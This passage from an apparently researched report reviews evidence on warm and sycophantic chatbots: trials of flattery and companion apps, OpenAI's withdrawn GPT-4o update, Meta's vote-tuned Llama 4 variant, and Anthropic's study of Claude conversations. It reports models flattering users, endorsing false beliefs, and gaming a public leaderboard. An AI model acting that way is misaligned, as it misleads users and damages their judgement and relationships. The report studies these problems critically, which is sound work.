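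Changes in beliefs about AI may matter more than changes in health. Participants who used relationship-seeking models became more inclined to think that AI systems in general are conscious, which didn't happen after a single session. This belief could make people more reluctant to let a developer shut a system down, the concern that Knox and colleagues raised. Kirk and colleagues also had participants discuss moral dilemmas and charitable donations with the model each week, but they left the results for a separate paper, so the trial doesn't yet show whether weeks of familiarity make a model more persuasive.

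### Three weeks of agreement

Some of the researchers behind the warm-training experiment have run a similar test of sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people in the United States. All used GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone. A sycophantic version affirmed the user's views, and a neutral version presented several perspectives without taking a side. Two of the studies added a challenging version that questioned the user's reasoning.

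The neutral version improves on the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, which compared endorsement only with condemnation. The model tended to affirm people even when not instructed to, so the researchers had to run each neutral reply through it a second time to remove the validation.

The first two studies compared what people want from an AI with what a sycophantic one gives them. When people were asked about a problem of their own, they wanted understanding and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI. But other participants, who discussed their problems with the two versions of the AI, felt that the sycophantic version gave more understanding and reassurance than the other (d = 0.54 for emotional support and 0.73 for recognition of their strengths). They found the two versions equally informative.

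In the third study, 592 people talked through a problem with one of the versions and then imagined raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who used the sycophantic version expected to need slightly more effort to make the other person understand (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Either might lead the man who missed his sister's birthday dinner to put off calling her.

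The fourth study lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Some had 12 conversations with an AI about personal matters, and a control group had none. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that affirmation might be harmful.

People who used the sycophantic version reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one, a small effect (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20). They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did and felt about as well understood by those people. They were also closer, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, to treating the AI as equal to friends and family for advice.

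Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that an assistant that always seems to understand makes other people seem worse by comparison. In the neutral group, people felt better understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for about 41 percent of the drop in satisfaction. This is a mild form of the loss of tolerance for friction that Knox and colleagues predicted.

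The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it heavily. Satisfaction was one of many outcomes, and the researchers had listed it in advance as exploratory. The control group didn't fill in the weekly surveys, so the study can't show whether flattery lowered satisfaction or the neutral version raised it. Among the main outcomes measured at the end, sycophancy had no detectable effect on intellectual humility, on how well people felt others understood them, or on whether they considered themselves better than average.

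### Does flattery wear off?

Over the three weeks, people continued to find the sycophantic version more helpful than the neutral one and to feel better after talking to it. They also felt increasingly understood by it. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people felt less understood each week and never found relationship-seeking models more helpful than cold ones.

The two experiments used different models, questions and topics, so several things could explain the contrast. Perhaps people tire of a model that acts like a friend but not of one that takes their side. If so, users' later ratings would help correct some excessive friendliness but very little flattery, and developers would have more reason to limit sycophancy directly.

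In the fifth study, 500 people described a problem, had three short exchanges with each of the three versions, and picked the one they would most like to go on talking to. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

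Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that letting users pick a style probably won't be enough to protect them, which is a problem for the compromise of a plain default with an optional warmer setting. But the versions had no labels, and nobody had told participants how flattery might affect them, so the study didn't test an informed choice. A large minority also preferred a version that didn't flatter them, even after such brief conversations.

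### Does a colder voice protect heavy users?

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, had 981 people use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Some typed, some talked to an emotionally expressive voice and some to a more distant, professional one. The researchers also varied whether people discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

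After adjusting for how long people used the chatbot, those with either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than those who typed. If human-like design harms people, the expressive voice should have done worst. Heavy users of the distant voice, however, socialised less and showed more compulsive use than heavy users of text. People who were already rather dependent on the chatbot after the first week finished less dependent if they had the expressive voice than if they had text.

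These comparisons are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the text replies were empathetic more often than those of either voice (47 percent of messages, against 43 for the expressive voice and 29 for the distant one), so text wasn't the cold option. Second, adjusting for time spent may hide part of the effect. People spent an average of 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, 5.6 with the distant one and 4.4 with text. If a more appealing design harms people by keeping them talking, comparing people who talked for equally long misses that harm.

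People who used the chatbot more each day also ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. This is a correlation, and loneliness may lead people to use a chatbot more. On average, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month, but there was no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), adds that the trial recruited 2,539 people, more than 60 percent of whom did not finish. It also found that a small number of ChatGPT's users account for a disproportionate share of its emotional use. In the trial, the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most were most often those with the expressive voice and no set topic. If harm is concentrated among such people, the average effect across all users could look harmless.

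### Replika against word games

An experiment with a real companion app found no overall harm. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships. The Replika group felt more need for company and support after one and two weeks, but this difference had disappeared by the end.

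With fewer than 80 people in each group, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. Ibrahim and colleagues found a drop in social satisfaction less than half that size, so the two results are compatible.

Guingrich and Graziano also asked how much people attributed feelings, consciousness and other human qualities to the chatbot. People who had wanted company at the start saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported a greater effect on their relationships. Guingrich and Graziano propose that chatbots influence people's social lives by seeming human, and this concerns them.

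The details are less worrying, because people who saw Replika as more human mostly said that it had helped their relationships, and their scores on a separate social health questionnaire were no different. The same people rated both how human the app seemed and how it affected their relationships, so someone enthusiastic about it might have scored it highly on everything. Even in the word-game group, people who saw the games as more human reported larger social effects. Because all the Replika users had the same app, the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer made it less human-like.

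Among people who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the study, 22 percent of the Replika group had used the app again, while 62 percent of the word-game group had kept playing. The word games were therefore more habit-forming than a product built for companionship, at least among people who hadn't sought out either.

### Attachment, addiction or neither

The evidence so far doesn't establish that people's bonds with chatbots resemble a child's tie to a parent, as the word "attachment" suggests, or a gambler's to a casino, as "dependency" suggests. According to *Human-AI attachment*, a review of the research, an attachment figure in the classical theory comforts a person in distress (a "safe haven") and gives them confidence to explore (a "secure base"). People seek to be near such a figure and suffer when separated from it. Some scholars in the field argue that research on chatbots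 has departed from this definition.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues provides only some of the evidence these criteria require. It recorded people's sadness at parting from the model and their wish to discuss problems with it. It didn't test whether they turned to the model first when they were upset, or whether having it made them bolder in other parts of their lives.

Showing that someone is addicted requires different evidence, such as loss of control and continued use despite harm. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) reject the label in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, which questions whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a sound concept. A systematic review, *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, finds that the available evidence does not establish emotional dependency on AI companions as a clinical disorder.

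Part of the difficulty is measurement. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that many scales of "AI dependence" adapt questions about social media or smartphones, and that some newer scales may not distinguish emotional dependence from practical dependence. A programmer who feels lost without a coding assistant could score highly without feeling any affection for it. Other scales measure a strong bond without measuring dependence. Definitions of addiction and attachment also overlap. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* describes research that defines addiction to generative AI as an excessive attachment that is difficult to stop.

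Other researchers find the comparison with human bonds useful. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) applies attachment theory to AI companions, but says the word-game result complicates the idea that they are inherently addictive. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), who study human relationships, take a middle position in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* They accept that people and chatbots can influence each other, talk often about many things and create a feeling of connection, as people do in close relationships.

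Whether users are described as addicted to a companion or fond of it affects which arguments support limiting how likeable it is. If they were addicted, their choice to keep using it would be weak evidence of what they wanted, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive user. If they are merely fond of it, a limit is harder to defend against the charge of paternalism. Fondness can still lead to pain, as it did for some users when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, but people also grieve for pets, and hardly anyone thinks pets should be less lovable as a result.

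### People who choose a companion

Almost everyone in these trials used a chatbot because researchers assigned it, usually for ten minutes a day or less. People who seek out a companion chatbot may be lonelier and may spend far longer with it. Kirk and colleagues found that a third of their participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 4 percent did so daily.

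In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their view of it resembled their view of their own companion. This suggests that experiments with assigned chatbots can reproduce some of what committed users feel. It could also mean that such people bring the same expectations to any chatbot, in which case redesigning one might change their feelings less than a developer hopes.

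Studies of people who chose to use AI companions report worse outcomes but can't show that the companions caused them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people had less contact with other humans. The study corrected statistically for people who dropped out. Even so, someone whose marriage is failing might see fewer people, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, without the chatbot causing any of it.

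A more direct test of a limit would recruit people who already talk to an AI companion every day and randomly give half of them a version that does less to build a relationship with them. The test would need to let participants switch to a rival app, because the changed version can't help people who stop using it.

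## What happened when companies made deployed models more or less liked

Companies change how their AI assistants talk to users several times a year, and hundreds of millions of people use the new versions. These changes are natural experiments, meaning that they expose people to something new without a researcher arranging it. They reach the lonely, devoted or distressed users who are missing from most trials. But nearly everyone gets the new version at about the same time, often along with other changes, so researchers seldom have a group to compare them with. The company that made the change also tends to hold most of the data.

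### The flattering GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This raised $w_A$, the weight on approval in the simplified reward formula. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy down.

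The thumbs signal is only a suspected cause. The same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't describe retraining the model without the new signal, which would have isolated the signal's effect.

Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated tests. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings, choices and usage with those of other users. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which none of the tests required for a release measured. OpenAI released the model because of the favorable test results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".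 Software developer Simon Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, considered this the company's biggest mistake.

The A/B test is the best evidence from the episode that people liked the flattering version, though OpenAI published no figures from it. But complaints began almost as soon as everyone had the model. By April 29, Nolan had reported that users thought the chatbot was sucking up to them (*Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*, 2025).

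Several explanations could reconcile the test with the complaints. The people who complained may have been a vocal minority, since an average rating can rise even as some users come to hate a product. Users also give a thumbs-up in reaction to one conversation, whereas irritation with praise may build up over several days. And once everyone had the model, people could compare screenshots, and anyone who saw it call a stranger's bad idea brilliant had good reason to discount what it said about their own ideas.

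The complaints suggest that the model flattered people more than they liked, as some of the short experiments would predict. The episode may therefore be a poor example of a model that was too well liked, though people often cite it as one. This matters for safety because public annoyance revealed a problem that OpenAI's tests had missed. A model that took people's side more subtly might have passed the same tests without annoying anyone.

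In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025), whose textbook explains approval training, asks whether the new version was a much better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, its pleasing manner did more harm in some conversations than in others, and withdrawing the whole update also removed some real improvements. Lambert disagrees with colleagues who suspect that OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose. He blames errors in training and testing, and reports that the people who shape models' behaviour at leading companies aren't thinking about user retention at all.

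OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company had also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The trials that lasted weeks suggest that giving it more weight would correct some excess friendliness but little flattery.

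### The colder GPT-5

Less than four months later, OpenAI had the opposite problem. On August 7, 2025, it replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which it presented as less effusive and less sycophantic. Many users protested, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some users had wanted more time to move work such as brainstorming to the new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

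Too much changed at once for the switch to GPT-5 to show what happens when a company makes an assistant less likeable. The Apple news site 9to5Mac notes that GPT-5 replaced several models, not just GPT-4o, and switched automatically between quick answers and longer reasoning. People who disliked the change may have been objecting to worse answers, losing their choice of model or having their routines disrupted. They also disagreed about what was wrong with the model's manner. According to the technology site TechRadar, users at first found GPT-5 both robotic and sycophantic compared with its predecessors.

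Some of the distress probably came from the change itself. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) cites a study which found that some users grieve when an AI companion's personality is updated. If people grieve for a familiar character, they might also protest when a company replaces a cold model with a warm one. To separate the effect of the change from the effect of the tone, a company would have to vary the tone for new users, who have no earlier model to miss.

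OpenAI responded by making its next model warmer. Its announcement, *GPT-5.1* (2025), said users had clearly asked for AI that is "enjoyable to talk to" as well as smart. OpenAI has since kept adjusting the tone in both directions. The table draws mainly on OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a running log of changes.

| Date | Change in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1 has a warmer, more conversational default tone |
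| December 2025 | Users can set warmth, enthusiasm and emojis separately |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more conversational |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more measured and grounded; OpenAI retires GPT-4o |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer caveats, then fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant becomes more natural in everyday conversation |
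| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol offers a correction when agreeing wouldn't be useful |

The two changes to GPT-5.2 Instant came less than three weeks apart. OpenAI seems to be searching for the right level by trial and error, without a way to measure whether it has found it.

The teasers that OpenAI removed in March illustrate the difference between wanting to continue a conversation and liking it. A reply that ends by hinting at a surprising fact may keep someone typing without pleasing them. Limiting features like this could shorten conversations without lowering users' approval of the company.

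### GPT-4o's retirement and ChatGPT's current settings

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good on February 13, 2026. It argued that newer models offered the warmth people had missed, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

That figure is hard to interpret because OpenAI didn't explain which users it had counted. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) points out that only paying subscribers had got the model back. If, hypothetically, 5 percent of users pay and the 0.1 percent is a share of all users, then 2 percent of those who could choose GPT-4o did so each day. They also had to select it by hand, and many people never change a default. GPT-4o had few remaining daily users, but the figure doesn't measure how many people would have preferred its manner if they had compared it with the alternatives.

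ChatGPT moved to the GPT-6 family in October 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list GPT-6 Sol as the chat model for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers, and GPT-6 Luna for free users and Go subscribers. In November the company began introducing GPT-6.2 and set a date for retiring GPT-5.6. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that fans of the older model called its replacement inferior, and that some found the change painful.

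This protest makes the one over GPT-4o look less like a special case. In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) described tuning GPT-5.6 to correct users more readily and to give shorter, more focused answers. Three months later, some users liked the model and didn't want to lose it. People can evidently grow fond of a model trained to contradict them, although they may have liked this one for other reasons, such as its accuracy.

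In December 2026 OpenAI restored ChatGPT's habit of calling people by name. Keverenge (2026) reports in *ChatGPT didn't want to address users by name* that the company had told an earlier model to use names less often, and admitted that this small change was an overcorrection.

Users can now choose much of ChatGPT's tone. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes a warmth setting that can be set to more, default or less. The lowest level is meant to make the tone emotionally neutral while keeping answers as long and as complete as before. A separate menu offers personalities such as Friendly, Candid and Efficient. OpenAI illustrates them with sample replies to someone who is worried because a friend read a message an hour ago and hasn't answered. The Efficient reply includes the line "You are assuming intent from silence." The Friendly reply is that the user is probably overthinking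 it, "but that's not a moral failing". Both replies question the user's worry, so these samples differ in warmth but not in how much they agree with the user.

This is close to the compromise of a plain default with an optional warmer setting, but OpenAI's help pages describe the settings only as matters of style. Instructions to be warmer can raise a model's error rate, so OpenAI could help users choose by publishing error and sycophancy rates at each level.

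### Rankings by public vote

Developers also compete for approval in public. On LMArena, a site formerly called Chatbot Arena, visitors vote for the unnamed model they prefer. The site ranks models by these votes, and companies quote the ranking when they launch a model.

In April 2025 Meta announced Llama 4, a family of open models, and advertised that one of them, Maverick, had come second on LMArena, a leaderboard based on human votes. The score came from an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation, which gave long, chatty answers full of emojis. The version people could download came about 32nd when LMArena tested it. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised to please human voters.

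The gap of about 30 places shows how much a developer can gain by tuning a model for votes. It doesn't show that the tuned version served people worse, because nobody compared the two versions on an independent measure of benefit. The versions may also have differed in more than style.

Companies can raise their scores without changing a model's manner. Lambert points to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study of how companies could exploit the ranking's lack of transparency, led by the research group Cohere Labs. The study found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before launching Llama 4. Even if the scores of 27 versions differed only by luck, the best would be about two standard deviations above their average.

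LMArena tightened its policies after the Llama 4 episode, and its default ranking now adjusts for the length and formatting of answers. This removes some of the reward for bullet points and padding, but it can't remove the reward Bhattacharjee and colleagues found for agreeing with voters who are wrong about moral or personal matters, because a short, plain answer can also agree with them.

Votes are also a poor guide to everyday use. Anyone can visit the site and vote, and many visitors are enthusiasts who test the models with questions they don't need answered and rarely have to live with the consequences of the advice.

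### What Claude's users approved of

The most detailed evidence on whether people approve of conversations that may harm them comes from Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, where a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

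A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each form of disempowerment. If Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot, the conversation would show severe potential for false beliefs. If a user told Claude "I only trust your ethical guidance", it would show severe potential for the user to adopt Claude's value judgments in place of their own.

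Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. The overall rate of moderate and severe cases was about 8 percent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1 percent in software development, which made up roughly 40 percent of use.

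In the conversations that risked distorting someone's beliefs, Claude was much more likely to endorse what the user already believed than to invent facts, which it seldom did. It sometimes used emphatic words such as "CONFIRMED", and the user would then build on the endorsement. In other conversations, Claude declared partners toxic or narcissistic, or wrote complete messages for users to send to them. Some people sent the messages and came back regretting it, typically with remarks like "It wasn't me." The man who missed his sister's birthday dinner could make the same mistake if he sent her an apology, or an angry defence, that he hadn't thought through.

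Signs that someone had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048 percent of conversations, and signs that someone had acted in a way that didn't fit their values appeared in 0.018 percent. These are probably underestimates, since a person who regrets following advice may never tell the chatbot. Among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, such signs were more common when users were strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. This could be because attachment increases a model's influence, but people who are already in trouble may also be more likely to get attached.

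Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three forms of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. But the share was well below average when users had acted against their values or accepted a judgment that wasn't theirs, probably because the researchers identified those cases partly by expressions of regret.

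This approval gap appeared in ordinary use, and it suggests that developers can use ratings to detect only harm that users notice. A person who has come to believe in a conspiracy, for example, might give the chatbot a thumbs-up because he thinks it showed him the truth.

However, the comparison is observational. Only some users rate their conversations, and those who do may differ from the rest. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. They may also have rated the reply highly because they were grateful for attention during a crisis, without thinking much about the advice. But similar patterns appeared across different subjects, so the result doesn't simply reflect higher ratings for personal conversations than for coding.

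Between late 2024 and late 2025, conversations with potential for disempowerment also became more common among those that users rated. The share rose sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it kept rising for months, which a single release can't fully explain. As models make fewer simple mistakes, people may have less reason to rate technical conversations, which would make personal ones a larger share of the sample.

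Sharma and colleagues then checked whether Anthropic's own training would encourage disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts that invited such replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one up to 32 times, and used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best answer. Choosing from more answers barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. This kind of preference model therefore seems safer than raw thumbs-up data, but it wouldn't remove the behaviour.

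Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and Claude graded its own conversations. The researchers report that more than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. That is an easy standard to meet on a four-level scale, because a grader who always answered "mild" would be more than one level off only for severe cases. But Anthropic gained little by publishing an unflattering result, and the researchers released their instructions so that others can test rival assistants.

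Anthropic later reported sycophantic behaviour on the same subjects, in 25 percent of conversations in which people sought guidance about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality, according to a passage that Willison quotes. A single limit on flattery across all uses would not account for this variation.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

OpenAI has published less detailed figures about emotional use. Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) reports the company's October 2025 estimates that, in a given week, about 0.07 percent of users showed signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15 percent sent messages suggesting heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues cite a figure of about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the percentages correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

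These numbers estimate how many users may be at risk, but they don't show whether ChatGPT contributed. In any group of 800 million people, many will be experiencing psychosis or mania in a given week. The attachment estimate is more closely tied to the product, but it depends on what people type, so it misses deeply attached users who never mention it and may count people who joke about being in love with ChatGPT.

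The low percentages fit an earlier study in which OpenAI automatically analyzed more than 3 million conversations, surveyed over 4,000 users, and found that emotional use is concentrated in a small group.

The October estimates might have been the baseline for a natural experiment, since OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer a few weeks later. If the company had published the same estimate before and after each change of tone, outsiders could have checked whether attachment rose and fell with warmth. They would still have had to allow for other changes, such as OpenAI's October 3 update to help GPT-5 recognise distress more reliably and direct people to crisis services.

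### Does a less likeable assistant lose users?

One argument against limiting how likeable models are is that users will leave for a less careful company. Many users of deployed systems have threatened to leave, but there is very little evidence about how many did.

ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 800 million in October 2025 to 1 billion in August 2026, a period that included GPT-4o's retirement and February's change to a more measured tone. Those changes didn't cause a collapse in use, but they could still have slowed growth, since OpenAI was also adding features and improving its free service, and nobody knows how many users a warmer ChatGPT would have had.

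When OpenAI announced the second retirement of GPT-4o, TechRadar reported renewed fury among the model's fans, some of whom joined a trend of cancelling ChatGPT subscriptions. That trend began with anger over OpenAI's deal to supply AI to the Pentagon, so even an exact count of cancellations wouldn't show how many people left because of the chatbot's manner.

OpenAI's conduct is indirect evidence that it takes the risk seriously. It restored GPT-4o after the protests, then made the next model warmer. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) describes users who had "openly rebelled" when ChatGPT's personality changed. A company might give way to such users because it expects to lose them, wants to avoid bad publicity or thinks they're right. OpenAI's incentives are also mixed. Lambert notes that extra usage raises its costs, but that widespread use is ChatGPT's biggest advantage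 over its rivals.

Companies could use data they already collect to measure how a less warm default affects whether users stay. In an A/B test, they could give that default to a random group of users and count how many are still active, or still paying, months later. OpenAI includes usage patterns in its A/B tests but did not report those results in its account of the April update. The closest evidence is Meta's finding that people who reacted with more hearts were more likely to return, which is only a correlation.

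If everyone who still chose GPT-4o in January 2026 had moved to a rival, OpenAI would have lost about 0.1 percent of its users, assuming its figure was a share of all users. In the earlier invented example, where the rival did three times as much harm per user, a limit backfired only if more than 9 percent of users switched. But the example treated all users as equally at risk. The people most likely to leave over a change of tone are probably those most attached to the old one, so losing even a few of them to a careless company could do more harm than losing the same number of typical users.

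## What people say they want, and the rules now written

A thumbs-up records one person's reaction to one answer. Researchers can also ask people, outside a conversation, how chatbots should behave in general. People's answers don't always match their ratings, and companies and governments have written only some of these preferences into their rules.

### Truthfulness and its several meanings

Naveed and Fain contrast their participants' low ratings for a firm model with Coelho and Hale's survey of what people want from AI. Coelho and Hale analysed 1,500 written answers from 75 countries. Truthfulness came up in 49 percent of them, and every other value came up in less than a quarter.

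But people meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with sources, others expert opinion, and others unpopular views. Some requested human-like behaviour, while others rejected it. Many distinguished what a model should do by default from what it should do on request. A choice between two replies can't record that distinction, but a developer would need it to design a plain default with an optional warmer setting.

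The survey and the ratings may not conflict, because someone can want the truth and still dislike a brusque manner. Hardly anyone would write that they want flattery, and people don't always recognise it, so a stated wish for truthfulness doesn't show that people would reject sycophancy in practice.

### A weekend of discussion

A deliberative poll surveys a cross-section of the public, gives them balanced information and time to argue, and then surveys them again. Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held one on chatbots in October 2023, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes how small groups met by video over a weekend, went through proposals with arguments for and against each, and put questions to panels of competing experts. A control group of 1,108 people only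 answered the two surveys.

The table shows the percentage in favour of each proposal before and after the discussions.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots should be human-like | 48 → 48 | 42 → 40 | 38 → 54 | 39 → 43 |
| They should be as human-like as possible, even if users aren't told | 27 → 24 | 17 → 15 | 18 → 19 | 23 → 19 |
| They should be as human-like as possible if users are told | 53 → 63 | 53 → 58 | 46 → 62 | 47 → 52 |
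| They may use a user's emotional cues to give support, if users are told | 64 → 68 | 67 → 76 | 58 → 69 | 55 → 61 |
| They may draw out a user's deepest feelings to give support, if users are told | 64 → 71 | 56 → 56 | 58 → 66 | 57 → 56 |
| They should offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 73 → 78 | 78 → 78 | 70 → 77 | 68 → 73 |
| Informed users may use them in any way, including for romance | 38 → 38 | 26 → 37 | 30 → 37 | 37 → 37 |

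Disclosure made the largest difference. After the discussions, no more than a quarter of people in any country favoured very human-like chatbots if users weren't told they were talking to an AI, but more than half in every country favoured them if users were told. Disclosure may not protect users as people expect, though, since it didn't weaken the effect of flattery in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues.

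Discussion didn't lead everyone to the same view. On a scale from 0 (never human-like) to 10 (as human-like as possible), the Spanish average rose by 0.78 points and the German average fell by 0.43. Some of the other changes came from undecided or neutral people taking a side. German support for allowing romance rose by 11.5 percentage points, while the combined share of undecided and neutral people fell by a similar amount and opposition stayed at about half.

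Most people accepted a chatbot as a friend but not as a romantic partner. However, their answers depended heavily on the wording. Another proposal was that people should be free to interact with chatbots "in any way they desire within legal bounds", whether informed or not. It had 64 percent support in Brazil and 42 percent in the United States, and more people favoured than opposed it in all four countries. Since 78 percent of Brazilians also wanted to limit chatbots to friendly companionship, at least 42 percent must have agreed with both proposals. In the United States, at least 15 percent did.

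The proposals about emotion also mentioned a benefit, "the greatest potential support", but no drawback. The discussion materials included arguments against each proposal, but the proposals about emotion might have received less support if their wording had mentioned that drawing out people's feelings could keep them talking longer. None of these proposals covered flattery, or whether a chatbot should be less likeable than its developer could make it.

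A second forum on generative AI took place in October 2024 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, participants favoured human-like AI agents that can respond to emotional cues, and they preferred options with transparency and user controls across topics. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* reports that the 887 participants supported personalised and culturally tailored agents, but it omits the finding on human-likeness. Companies that sponsor such forums can choose which results to publicise and which to act on.

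### Are considered opinions a better standard than ratings?

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes using deliberative polls to judge how AI models influence people. People might agree on what counts as a fair way to change someone's mind, even if they never agree on which way a model should move opinion about taxes. If conversations with a model shift opinions in the same direction as a balanced public discussion does, that is some evidence that the model's influence is legitimate. In this report's terms, the poll is a rough check on whether influence is calibrated.

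Researchers tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, with 4,088 people in the United States. Each person rated proposals on one topic, talked to a model, and rated the proposals again. Three quarters discussed their topic with the model, and the others talked about travel. The 65 proposals came from four earlier polls, including the American part of Meta's 2023 forum.

Where the polls had moved average opinion, the models tended to move it in the same direction. The travel conversations showed no such pattern, so discussing the topic seems to have caused it. When participants rated how accurate, compelling and enjoyable the models were, they scored GPT-5 significantly lower than the others on most of these measures. Yet Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the models' effects on opinion, so a developer who had only the ratings would have learned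 almost nothing about influence.

Less reassuringly, people's opinions moved further apart after the conversations with models. The standard deviation rose by about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, whereas the polls had reduced it by 0.13. The difference from the travel group wasn't statistically significant. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear more than political opponents would, but they didn't test this. If they are right, a model could pass a test based on average opinion while flattering people on both sides.

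Considered opinion has advantages over ratings as a guide to design. People give it after hearing the case against their first reaction, and the chatbot they are judging isn't praising them at the time. A representative forum also includes people who don't use chatbots but are affected by other people's use of them, like the sister in the birthday quarrel.

But the method has weaknesses, several of which Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. Somebody has to choose the experts and write the briefing. Opinions about a fast-changing technology go out of date, and the 2023 forum took place before most of the experiments on warmth and sycophancy. A model might also give people a better argument than the forum's experts did, and it would then score lower on a test that compared it with the forum. For reasons like these, Hewitt and colleagues advise against using the polls as a training target.

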